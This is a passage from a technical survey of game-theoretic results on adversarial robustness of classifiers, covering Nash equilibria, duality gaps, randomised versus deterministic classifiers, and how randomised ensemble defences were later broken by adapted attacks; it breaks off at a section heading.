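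In the Gaussian example under the mass penalty, suppose the attacker moves class $+1$ inputs between 0 and 0.5 left by 0.5, and class $-1$ inputs between $-0.5$ and 0 right by 0.5. The defender's best response is to swap its answers in these two intervals. The table gives the resulting error rates, before subtracting the penalty.

| Classifier | No attack | Attack aimed at the original classifier | Best attack on this classifier |
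|---|---|---|---|
| Original, boundary at 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Answers swapped in both strips | 21.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

The new classifier is more accurate against the old attack than any classifier can be on unaltered data, because the direction in which an input moved reveals its label. But it has three decision boundaries instead of one, and an attacker who adapts to it succeeds on half of all inputs. The defender then has reason to relabel again.

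The theorem covers binary classification with classifiers that take the sign of a continuous function and data in which both classes occur everywhere. Its argument also requires the classifier to have a decision boundary, so it doesn't rule out equilibria in which the classifier always gives the same answer. Suppose that both classes follow the same bell curve and 90% of the data belong to class $+1$. Always answering $+1$ is then the best response to an adversary that doesn't attack, and not attacking is the best response to a classifier that never changes its answer. This pair is a pure equilibrium even with a penalty.

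### The hardest pair of distributions

Pydi and Jog let the attacker make changes without penalty, as in the standard min-max objective. The defender may choose any measurable region of $\mathbb{R}^d$ in which to answer $+1$, however irregular its boundary. The attacker replaces the class distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$ with $p'_+$ and $p'_-$, each within $\epsilon$ of the original in the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. This means that one can turn the original distribution into the new one without moving any probability mass further than $\epsilon$.

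For two classes of any relative size and a loss that counts errors, they proved that the duality gap is zero and that both players have optimal strategies, which form a pure Nash equilibrium. A pure strategy for the attacker here is a choice of distributions, so it may still send half of the inputs at one point to the left and half to the right. If the data have probability densities, the attacker needs only a deterministic rule, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) note when they restate the theorem in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*.

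The proof uses a property of adversarial risk that resembles convexity. Let $v(A)$ be the probability that an input starts within $\epsilon$ of a region $A$, so that the attacker can move it there. For any two regions,

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\ \le\ v(A)+v(B).$$

Set functions with this property are called 2-alternating capacities. Statisticians proved a minimax theorem for them in the 1970s, in work on hypothesis tests that tolerate corrupted data.

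The equilibrium also gives a formula for the lowest achievable adversarial risk. If the classes are equally common,

$$\min_{A}\ \text{adversarial risk}(A)\;=\;\max_{p'_+,\,p'_-}\ \tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(p'_+,p'_-)\big),$$

where the total variation distance TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The expression on the right is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can have on the shifted data. The best adversarial risk is therefore the ordinary error rate on the hardest pair of distributions within the attacker's reach. In the Gaussian example the hardest pair is the two curves centred at $0.5$ and $-0.5$. Their total variation distance is 0.383, which gives 30.9% again.

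One can also compute the best adversarial risk by pairing inputs of one class with inputs of the other that are at most $2\epsilon$ away. The attacker can move both inputs in a pair to their midpoint, where any classifier gets exactly one of them wrong. The best adversarial risk is half the largest share of inputs that can be paired in this way. It is zero when the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, but it can be positive even if a perfect classifier exists for the unaltered data.

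### Why both theorems hold

A data set with two inputs shows the difference. Class $+1$ is at $1$ and class $-1$ is at $-1$, both are equally common, and $\epsilon=1$, so the only point both can reach is $0$. If changes carry no penalty, the attacker moves both classes to $0$, and the defender is wrong half the time whichever label it gives that point. This is a pure equilibrium with a loss of $0.5$.

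A mass penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ turns the same game into matching pennies. If the classifier outputs $+1$ at 0, the attacker gains by moving class $-1$ there but would incur the penalty for no gain by moving class $+1$. Every point moved to 0 then belongs to class $-1$, so the defender switches the output to $-1$, and the attacker switches to moving class $+1$. A defender who commits first loses 0.45, which is an error rate of 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.05. An attacker who commits first does best to move both classes, for a payoff of $0.5-0.1=0.40$, so the duality gap is 0.05.

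Under the mass penalty, the gap is at most $\lambda$ if the players have the strategies that Pydi and Jog allow. The penalty lowers the payoff by at most $\lambda$ whatever the players do, so it cannot hurt a defender who commits first, and it lowers what an attacker who commits first can secure by at most $\lambda$. Since the two values are equal without the penalty, they differ by at most $\lambda$ with it. For the norm penalty, the bound is $\lambda\epsilon$. The equilibrium of the game without a penalty also remains an approximate equilibrium when the penalty is added. The defender cannot gain by changing strategy alone, and the attacker can gain at most the penalty on its needless perturbations. A very small penalty therefore rules out an exact equilibrium but only slightly changes what either player can secure.

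An exact equilibrium does exist if the classifier may answer with probabilities. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2024), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, studied such soft classifiers, whose loss is 1 minus the probability they give to the correct label. They proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of classes if the cost of a change is symmetric, zero when the input stays the same, and lower semi-continuous (it may drop suddenly at a point but not jump up there), and if changes of limited cost cannot move an input arbitrarily far. Both of Pinot and colleagues' penalties meet these conditions. With two inputs and $\lambda=0.1$, a classifier that gives each label probability $\tfrac12$ at 0 has a loss of 0.40, exactly what the attacker can guarantee by moving first.

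A soft classifier that draws its answer from these probabilities is a randomised classifier, so the defender plays a mixed strategy in this equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues likewise found no gap when both sides randomise.

When there are two classes and the attacker can make any change within reach without penalty, the defender can do as well with a hard classifier as with a soft one. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a soft classifier gives to $+1$. For an input of class $+1$, the attacker moves to the point within reach where $f$ is lowest, which is also the worst point for every hard classifier that answers $+1$ where $f(x)\ge t$. The risk of the soft classifier is therefore the average of the risks of these hard classifiers over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. García Trillos and colleagues concluded that if the soft classifier is optimal, almost every threshold gives an optimal hard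 classifier.

This argument fails when the attacker incurs a penalty for moving inputs. In the example with two inputs, each hard classifier has a loss of 0.45, but the soft classifier that averages them has a loss of 0.40. Against the soft classifier, the attacker must move both classes, and incur the penalty for both, to gain as much as it would by moving one class against a hard classifier.

### Best commitments and transferable attacks

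One conclusion Pinot and colleagues drew from their theorem is that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense", because a classifier retrained against one attack is always open to a different one. This is true of a defender who keeps responding to the latest attack, but a defender who commits to one classifier can still have a best choice. In the Gaussian example, no classifier has a lower adversarial risk than the one with its boundary at 0, and swapping the answers in the strips helps only until the attacker responds.

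They also conclude that an attack designed to work against every classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a particular classifier. The absence of an equilibrium proves this only if each player has an optimal strategy when moving first. The general attack's disadvantage is no larger than the duality gap, so it is at most $\lambda$ under the mass penalty.

When changes are free, Frank and Niles-Weed reached nearly the opposite conclusion, proving that an attack that is optimal for an attacker who moves first is also a best response to every optimal classifier. They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which altered inputs made for one network also fool another. On this view, the vulnerability comes more from the data than from any particular model. For example, moving every input 0.5 towards the other class makes any classifier wrong on at least 30.9% of the Gaussian data.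 Applying the result to real networks is conjecture, since the theorem covers exact optima and trained networks may be far from them. Frank and Niles-Weed also leave open how to compute these attacks.

### Optimal classifiers for other losses and more classes

It is not obvious that a best robust classifier exists. Without an attacker, the defender can choose the more likely label for each input separately. With an attacker, the label at one point affects the loss of every input within $\epsilon$ of it, so the defender has to choose all the labels together. Defining the risk also takes care, because the set of points within $\epsilon$ of a Borel set, the standard kind of measurable set, need not be a Borel set. Pydi and Jog solved this by working with a larger family of sets, and García Trillos and colleagues proved that an optimal soft classifier exists among the Borel functions.

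Frank and Niles-Weed extended the theory from the error count to surrogate losses for two classes. Their loss has the form $\ell(yf(x))$, where $f$ is a real-valued score and $\ell$ is non-negative, never increases, is lower semi-continuous and tends to zero for large scores. The logistic loss qualifies, and so do many losses that aren't convex. For all of them the duality gap is zero and both players have optimal strategies, although the optimal score may be infinite at some inputs. A score and an attack are both optimal exactly when

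- the attack causes the largest possible loss against that score, and
- the score minimises the ordinary loss on the attacked data.

These conditions make the Gaussian example easy to solve for the logistic loss. On unaltered data the best score is $2x$, the logarithm of the odds that an input belongs to class $+1$. After every input has moved 0.5 towards the other class, the log-odds are $x$. Against an increasing score such as $x$, moving every input by the full 0.5 is the best attack, so both conditions hold. The robust score $x$ has the same decision boundary as $2x$ and half the slope. Every move helps the attacker here, because the logistic loss keeps rising as an input gets closer to the other class, even if the input is still classified correctly.

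In general, a minimiser of the surrogate need not have the lowest adversarial risk. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that a score that minimises the worst-case margin loss does. The margin loss is 1 for wrong answers and falls linearly to 0 as the correct score grows to a chosen margin. The result holds because this loss is never below the error count, and the two have the same minimum against the hardest pair of distributions.

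With three classes, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even if changes carry no penalty. One example has three equally common classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length $2\epsilon$. Any two classes can meet at the midpoint of a side, but no point is within reach of all three. A hard classifier can protect at most one class, because two protected classes would need different answers at the midpoint between them, so its adversarial risk is at least $\tfrac23$. A soft classifier that splits its answer evenly at each midpoint has a risk of $\tfrac12$. An attacker who moves first can also secure $\tfrac12$ by sending half of each class to each of its two midpoints, which leaves a gap of $\tfrac16$ for hard classifiers.

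The adversarial risk can also depend on whether the attacker may move an input by exactly $\epsilon$. In the example with two inputs, the risk is $\tfrac12$ if moves of exactly 1 are allowed and 0 if they must be shorter. García Trillos and colleagues proved that the two rules give different risks for at most countably many values of $\epsilon$. They leave open how large a neural network must be to approximate an optimal robust classifier, and whether their results extend to cross-entropy with many classes.

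### A fixed classifier with a defended input

Pal and Vidal, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found a pure equilibrium in a different game, in which the classifier $f$ is fixed and its outputs on unaltered inputs are treated as correct. The attacker adds a change $a(x)$ to the input, and the defender adds a change $v$ before the classifier sees it. Both changes have length at most $\epsilon$. The defender doesn't know the original input and must use the same $v$, or the same distribution over $v$, for every input.

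Pal and Vidal assume that the decision boundary is flat within $2\epsilon$ of each input. The attacker's best response to any defence is then the fast gradient method, a single step of length $\epsilon$ straight towards the boundary:

$$a(x)=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

The defender's best response is a $v$ that protects as many inputs as possible. On a line with one boundary, the vulnerable inputs fill an interval of length $2\epsilon$ around it, so the best the defender can do is move this interval to where the data are thinnest. Pal and Vidal call their defence randomised smoothing because it draws $v$ at random from all the best choices. But they note that always using a single best $v$ works equally well, so the game has a pure equilibrium.

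Pal and Vidal tested the result on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits. The gradient attack reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%. Against the projected-gradient attack, the defence raised accuracy from 71.9% to 94.0%. They had replaced the classifier's boundary with a flat one around each input, so the experiment does not test whether the flatness assumption holds for real networks. They defend the assumption by arguing that a network's flat pieces meet only in a set of zero volume. But the assumption fails for any input within $2\epsilon$ of such a meeting point, and those inputs can fill a large volume.

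The table sets the assumptions of these theorems side by side.

| Source | Attacker's penalty | Defender's choice | Classes | Loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Mass or norm | Sign of a continuous function | 2 | Error count | No pure equilibrium, unless the classifier is constant |
| Pydi and Jog | None | Any measurable region | 2 | Error count | Pure equilibrium |
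| Frank and Niles-Weed | None | Any Borel score, possibly infinite | 2 | Surrogate | Optimal score and attack, no gap |
| García Trillos and colleagues | None, mass, norm and others | Soft classifier | Any number | 1 minus the probability of the correct label | Equilibrium; a hard classifier suffices for 2 classes without a penalty |
| Pal and Vidal | None | One shift for all inputs, with a fixed classifier | 2 | Error count, locally flat boundary | Pure equilibrium |

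## When does a randomised classifier beat every deterministic one?

Soft classifiers closed the duality gap in the game with a penalty for changes and the game with three classes, where hard classifiers could not. Meunier and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for almost any family of classifiers if the defender may draw a classifier at random and the attacker may also randomise. But a zero gap means only that the order of moves doesn't matter. Whether randomising lowers the adversarial risk depends on which deterministic classifiers the defender could have used instead, and on the number of classes.

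### The zero-gap theorem

The defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over a set $\Theta$ of classifiers, such as all the weight settings of one network, and draws a classifier from it for each query. As in Pydi and Jog's game, the attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ from the set $\mathcal{A}_\epsilon$ of all distributions that result from moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ and keeping its label. The theorem states that

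$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y)\;=\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{A}_\epsilon}\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y),$$

where the infimum is a value that the defender can approach as closely as it likes but may not reach. It assumes that

- closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with any norm,
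- the loss is measurable and lies between zero and some fixed bound, and
- for each classifier, the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, so it may jump up at a point but not drop there.

The theorem holds without convexity and for any number of classes. With two classes, it applies to the error count of neural networks with continuous activation functions, provided that a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

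The proof first shows that the adversarial risk of a fixed $\mu$ equals the largest expected loss over $\mathcal{A}_\epsilon$. This turns the problem into a game whose payoff is linear in each of $\mu$ and $Q$. The set $\mathcal{A}_\epsilon$ is convex, and it is compact because no input moves further than $\epsilon$. Fan's minimax theorem then gives the equality. The theorem requires only one player's strategy set to be compact, so $\Theta$ can be unbounded.

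A defender who moves second gains nothing by randomising, because a mixture of classifiers can't beat its best member on fixed data. An attacker who moves first can therefore secure the same loss whether or not the defender may randomise. If the defender must use a deterministic classifier, any gap that remains between the loss when the defender moves first and the loss when the attacker does is exactly the amount by which randomising would lower the risk.

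### Approximate and exact equilibria

For every $\delta>0$ the game has an approximate equilibrium, in which the attacker plays optimally and the defender's risk is within $\delta$ of the best possible. The defender also has an optimal strategy, which makes the equilibrium exact, if $\Theta$ is finite, or if $\Theta$ is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in the weights.

The second condition holds for a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which varies continuously with the weights, but it usually fails for the error count. Suppose all inputs of class $-1$ are at $-1$, inputs of class $+1$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classes are equally common, and $\epsilon=0.5$. Each classifier predicts $+1$ above a threshold $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and an input exactly at the threshold counts as an error. With $\theta=-0.5+s$ for a small positive $s$, the risk is $s/2$. At $\theta=-0.5$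 it jumps to $\tfrac12$, because the attacker can move every input of class $-1$ onto the threshold. The defender can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes but cannot reach zero, even by randomising.

Meunier and colleagues also showed that deterministic classifiers already have a zero gap when the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex. Averaging the parameters of the classifiers in a mixture then gives a single classifier that is at least as good as the mixture. This result covers the logistic loss of a linear model with bounded weights and inputs, but not the model's error count.

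### Two classifiers and three points

Their motivating example has inputs of class $-1$ at 0 and inputs of class $+1$ at $-1$ and $1$. Class $-1$ makes up half of the data, each of the other two points has a quarter, and $\epsilon=1$. The defender has two classifiers, with scores

$$f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12,\qquad f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12 .$$

The classifier $f_1$ predicts $+1$ to the left of $-\tfrac12$, and $f_2$ predicts $+1$ to the right of $\tfrac12$. Each has an ordinary error rate of $\tfrac14$ and an adversarial risk of 1. To make $f_1$ misclassify every input, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to $-1$ and all the others to 0.

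Suppose the defender instead picks $f_1$ or $f_2$ with equal probability. Both classify 0 as $-1$, so the attacker still succeeds on every input of class $+1$. But the attacker must move an input of class $-1$ either left, where only $f_1$ misclassifies it, or right, where only $f_2$ does, so this attack succeeds half the time. The risk of the mixture is therefore $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

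The mixture beats both of its members, but it doesn't beat every deterministic classifier. The constant classifier that always answers $-1$ is wrong only on class $+1$, so its adversarial risk is $\tfrac12$. No classifier can do better, since the attacker can move every input of both classes to the same point. Averaging the scores of $f_1$ and $f_2$ produces this constant classifier, because the average is $-\tfrac12$ everywhere. Randomising helped only because the defender was limited to choosing between $f_1$ and $f_2$.

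### When a mixture beats its members

How much a mixture gains over its members depends on how often their weaknesses differ. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, made this exact with a quantity they call the matching penny gap. For an example $(x,y)$, it is

$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\mu(\text{members the attacker can fool})-\mu(\text{members the attacker can fool with one change}),$$

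where the last term refers to the change that fools the largest share. The risk of the mixture $h_\mu$ is then the average risk of its members minus the average gap:

$$R(h_\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi_\mu(x,y)].$$

In the three-point example, the gap is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ for inputs at 0 and zero elsewhere. Its average is $\tfrac14$, which gives $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$ again.

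A mixture never does worse than its average member, but the defender could simply use the best one. Some mixture beats every classifier in the family if and only if there is a $\mu$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi_\mu(x,y)]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)]-\inf_h R(h).$$

Suppose two networks have adversarial risks of 30% and 40%. An even mixture has an average member risk of 35%, so it beats the better network only if its average gap exceeds 5 percentage points. The gap is $\tfrac12$ for each example on which the attacker can fool each network, but not both with the same change, and zero for all others. Such examples must therefore make up more than 10% of the data. If they make up less, the defender should use the better network alone.

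Randomising over a family of classifiers can reduce the risk from 1 to 0. In one example, a single input at the origin has label $+1$, and the family contains every linear classifier whose boundary lies at distance exactly $\epsilon$ and that labels points on the boundary $-1$. The attacker can fool any one of them by moving the input to the point where its boundary touches the threat set, but each boundary touches it at a different point. Every member therefore has a risk of 1, while a classifier drawn from a continuous distribution over directions has a risk of 0. The deterministic classifier that always answers $+1$ also has a risk of 0, but it is not in this family. Mixing gives no gain when the classifiers have parallel boundaries, where each decision region is the same shape grown by a different amount, because any change that fools the hardest one to fool also fools the others.

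### Two classes: thresholds do as well

In both examples, a deterministic classifier from outside the family matched or beat the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that with two classes, for every randomised classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. Their result covers mixtures and classifiers that add random noise to their inputs or weights. It follows from the threshold argument that García Trillos and colleagues applied to soft classifiers.

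Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers $+1$, and let $h_t$ be the deterministic classifier that answers $+1$ wherever $h(x)\ge t$. As with soft classifiers, the risk of $h$ is the average of the risks of its thresholded versions:

$$R(h)=\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt .$$

At least one threshold therefore gives a risk no higher than $R(h)$.

For the mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the probability of answering $+1$ is $\tfrac12$ beyond $\pm\tfrac12$ and zero between them. Thresholds up to $\tfrac12$ give a classifier that answers $+1$ whenever either member does, and its adversarial risk is 1. Higher thresholds require both members to answer $+1$, which never happens, so they give the constant classifier, whose risk is $\tfrac12$. These two risks average $\tfrac34$. The choice of threshold matters, because a vote that resolved ties in favour of $+1$ would be worse than the mixture.

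For a randomised ensemble, the better deterministic classifier is a weighted vote of the same members with a suitable threshold. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, it is a slight generalisation of randomised smoothing, a method that returns the most likely answer under noise. Mixing therefore can't help within a family whose decision regions are closed under unions and intersections, meaning that the union and overlap of any two decision regions are also decision regions of the family. This is because every threshold of a finite mixture produces a region that can be built from its members' regions by unions and intersections.

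Linear classifiers are not closed in this sense, and a random mixture of them can have a lower adversarial risk than any single one, even with two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which half of the data lies at one input of class 1 and a sixth lies at each of three inputs of class 0. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below $\tfrac13$, but an even mixture of two optimal ones has a risk of $\tfrac14$. Thresholding that mixture at some level gives a deterministic classifier that does at least as well, but it isn't linear.

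Networks of a fixed size are restricted too, so for them the comparison is partly about computation, because a vote has to run every member on every query while the randomised ensemble runs only one. The theorem also gives no method for finding good members or the right threshold.

These results apply to an attacker who faces no penalty for changing inputs. Pinot and colleagues had claimed that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier performs better, but their attacker does face a penalty, and the threshold argument fails in that setting.

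### Three or more classes

The threshold argument also fails with three classes. If a randomised classifier splits its answer evenly between two of them at some point, a threshold below $\tfrac12$ selects both labels and a threshold above it selects neither. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) worked out what replaces the threshold argument for data with finitely many points.

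They record the conflicts among the data in a hypergraph, a graph whose edges may join more than two points. A group of points forms an edge if all of them have different labels and their threat sets share at least one point. For each data point $i$, let $q_i$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label anywhere in the threat set of $i$. At a place that all the points of an edge $e$ can reach, the probabilities of their different labels add up to at most 1. Hence

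$$\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le 1\qquad\text{for every edge } e .$$

Conversely, for any numbers $q_i$ between 0 and 1 that satisfy these constraints, there is a classifier that achieves them. At each place, it gives each label a probability equal to the largest $q_i$ among the data points of that class within reach, and assigns any leftover probability to an arbitrary label. If point $i$ has probability $w_i$, the best robust accuracy (1 minus the adversarial risk) is the maximum of $\sum_i w_iq_i$ under these constraints. Finding the best deterministic classifier is an integer programme called set packing, because each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1. Randomisation allows fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear programme. The defender's gain from randomising is the difference between the two maxima.

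The equilateral triangle with three equally common classes is small enough to solve by hand. Put its corners at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, with Euclidean distance as the limit on changes. The points are $\sqrt2$ apart, so their threat sets overlap in pairs once $\epsilon$ reaches $\sqrt2/2\approx0.707$. All three first meet at the centre of the triangle, when $\epsilon$ reaches $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$. Between these values the constraints are

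$$q_1+q_2\le1,\qquad q_2+q_3\le1,\qquad q_1+q_3\le1 .$$

If one $q_i$ is 1, the other two must be 0, which gives the same deterministic risk of $\tfrac23$ as before. Adding the three constraints gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le\tfrac32$, so setting every $q_i$ to $\tfrac12$ is optimal and the randomised risk is again $\tfrac12$. The table shows how both risks depend on $\epsilon$.

| $\epsilon$ | Threat sets that overlap | Deterministic risk | Randomised risk |
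|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.707 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.707 to 0.816 | Each pair, but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.816 or more | All three | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The middle row agrees with the paper's general result that, for $K$ classes arranged in the same way, randomising lowers the risk by at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac1K$, which is $\tfrac16$ for three classes. With ten classes, the risk falls from 0.9 for the best deterministic classifier to 0.5 for the randomised one.

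This all assumes that the attacker has one try and can't predict which classifier will be drawn. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention research on attackers who may try repeatedly and need to succeed only once. If the defender draws afresh for each query, an attacker with two tries defeats the randomised classifier in the triangle with probability $\tfrac34$, which is worse than the deterministic risk of $\tfrac23$. No other choice of $q$ beats the deterministic risk, because the chance of surviving both tries is $q_i^2$, and under the constraints the sum of these squares is largest when one class is fully protected and the others not at all.

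### Which data reward randomising

For a given set of labelled points, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that some choice of probabilities makes randomising useful if and only if the conflicts contain at least one of these patterns:

- a group of points whose threat sets overlap in pairs but have no point in common to all, as in the triangle;
- a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours;
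- the reverse of such a ring, where the pairs that do *not* conflict form the ring.

The effect also occurs without a triangle, as in a ring of five equally likely points. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, because a third would be next to one of the others, so its risk is at least $\tfrac35$. A randomised classifier can again set every $q_i$ to $\tfrac12$, which gives a risk of $\tfrac12$.

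None of the patterns on the list can occur with two classes. Conflicts then join only points of opposite classes, so three points can never all conflict with one another. The labels around any ring must also alternate, so its length is even. This confirms for finite data that randomising doesn't help with two classes.

The patterns are necessary but not sufficient, because the probabilities also matter. If the points of the triangle have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, protecting the most common class gives an accuracy of 0.6, while setting every $q_i$ to $\tfrac12$ gives only 0.5. In the triangle, randomising helps only if every class makes up less than half of the data. An algorithm can check for the patterns in polynomial time, but deciding whether the gain reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

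The norm also affects which overlap patterns can occur. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, threat sets are cubes, and if every two cubes in a collection overlap, they all share a common point. This follows from the same property of intervals on a line, applied to each coordinate separately. The triangle pattern therefore can't occur with the usual pixel-wise threat set, but longer odd rings can. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used large triangle-free graphs to construct data for which the gain comes arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12$ under any $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$, including $\ell_\infty$. These constructions may need many dimensions and classes. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such patterns matter in real data, and its theorems don't cover continuous distributions.

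### Replacing the random draw with a majority vote

If the attacker's changes carry no penalty, randomising can at best halve the adversarial risk of the best deterministic classifier, however many classes there are. To see this, take a randomised classifier with adversarial risk $r$, and build a deterministic one that returns whichever label the randomised one outputs with probability above $\tfrac12$, or any label if there is none. The deterministic classifier fails only on examples where the attacker can raise the randomised classifier's error probability to $\tfrac12$ or more. Such examples make up at most $2r$ of the data, so the deterministic classifier's risk is at most $2r$. The arrangement of $K$ classes comes close to this limit when $K$ is large, with a deterministic risk of $1-\tfrac1K$ and a randomised risk of $\tfrac12$.

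In practice the exact probabilities are often unknown, for example when a network adds continuous noise. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, replace them with a sample. They draw the random numbers $t$ times in advance, keep these draws for good, and return the majority vote of the $t$ resulting classifiers. If the attacker can choose among $N$ altered versions of each input, they take

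$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

for a margin $\eta$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draws, the adversarial risk of the vote is then at most $\delta$ plus the share of examples on which the attacker can raise the original error probability to $\tfrac12-\eta$ or more. That share is at most $2r/(1-2\eta)$. With $r=5\%$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=1\%$, the bound is 13.5%.

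The number of votes $t$ depends on $N$ because the vote has to be right on every altered version at once. For a single version with an error probability below $\tfrac12-\eta$, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows, so $t$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $N$ to cover all of them. The theorem gives no useful bound for an infinite threat set, and even a realistic finite set requires a very large number of votes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with $\epsilon=8$ each can take up to 17 whole-number values, so $N$ is about $17^{3072}$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=1\%$, the formula gives 87 million votes. With a sharper constant from Hoeffding's inequality, it would still give about 435,000.

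The bound is also vacuous when the attacker can raise the error probability to $\tfrac12$ on every example, as in the three-point example and the triangle. A majority vote can replace a randomised classifier that is right most of the time under attack, but not one that only limits the attacker to a 50% chance of success.

Ahmadi and colleagues tried a variant that needs less computation on CIFAR-10, starting from a defence that fills part of a network's first layer with random filters and redraws them for each query. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and let them vote. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the vote classified 63.0% of images correctly, against 62.5% for a majority vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%. Fixing the randomness therefore did not reduce accuracy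 under attack in this test. However, the experiment does not test the theorem, because each network was trained with its own filters. The absolute figures are also somewhat suspect, because AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD but did less damage here, which suggests that the attacks missed changes that would have fooled the vote.

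## Did randomised ensembles survive attacks designed for them?

They mostly did not. The large gains in robustness reported for several randomised defences vanished when researchers designed attacks for them. Some ensembles have kept an advantage of a few percentage points, but training them takes a lot of computation.

### Random noise

Many randomised defences add noise to a single network, for example by transforming the input at random. The noise hinders an ordinary PGD attack, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be of little use against the next. In expectation over transformation (EOT), a method from Athalye and colleagues, the attacker instead follows the average gradient over many draws. Averaging over $k$ independent draws reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt k$.

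*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) lists randomised defences that failed. A classifier that randomly transformed its inputs won a competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, and Athalye and colleagues then broke it. Another defence applied a barrage of random transformations. Its reported accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, was impressive, but other researchers broke it three years later. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, now treats randomness at prediction time as a reason to exclude a defence.

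### Boosted adversarial training

If an ensemble picks one of a few known networks, the attacker can compute the average exactly, so noise alone gives no protection. The hope is instead that no single change fools every member. Pinot and colleagues tried to achieve this with boosted adversarial training, which has three steps:

1. Train a robust network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Alter the training images to fool the robust network, and train an added network on the altered images. Nobody attacks the added network during its training.
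3. Answer each query with the robust network with probability 0.8 and with the added network with probability 0.2.

The mixture classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 40% and 26%. The mixture lost two or three percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

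Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the 55%. Suppose the attacker targets only the robust network. If that network is right 42% of the time, like the single network in the comparison, the accuracy of the mixture is at most $0.8\times0.42+0.2\times1=53.6\%$, even if the added network never makes a mistake. Attacking the robust network alone would therefore have lowered accuracy more than the attack on the mixture did.

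### Why averaging misses the best attack

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already reported that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD on the average loss can fail in this way because each step follows a weighted sum of the members' gradients, and that direction may fool none of them.

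For example, take an input at the origin with label $+1$ and two equally likely linear classifiers with scores

$$f_1(x)=0.8-x_1,\qquad f_2(x)=0.8-x_2 .$$

The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Moving it to $(1,0)$ fools $f_1$ but not $f_2$, so the attack succeeds half the time. No allowed change fools both, because both coordinates would have to reach 0.8, which takes a move of 1.13.

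The gradients of the two losses point along different axes, so PGD on the average loss moves along the diagonal and stops at $(0.71,\,0.71)$. Both scores there are still 0.09, so neither classifier makes a mistake. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because the average logistic loss is 0.648 at this point and only 0.585 at $(1,0)$, where one classifier is fooled.

Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in neural networks. They gave PGD ten random starts per image, which lets it find changes to the image with a higher average loss. The measured accuracy of a boosted ensemble rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

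### Attacking one member at a time

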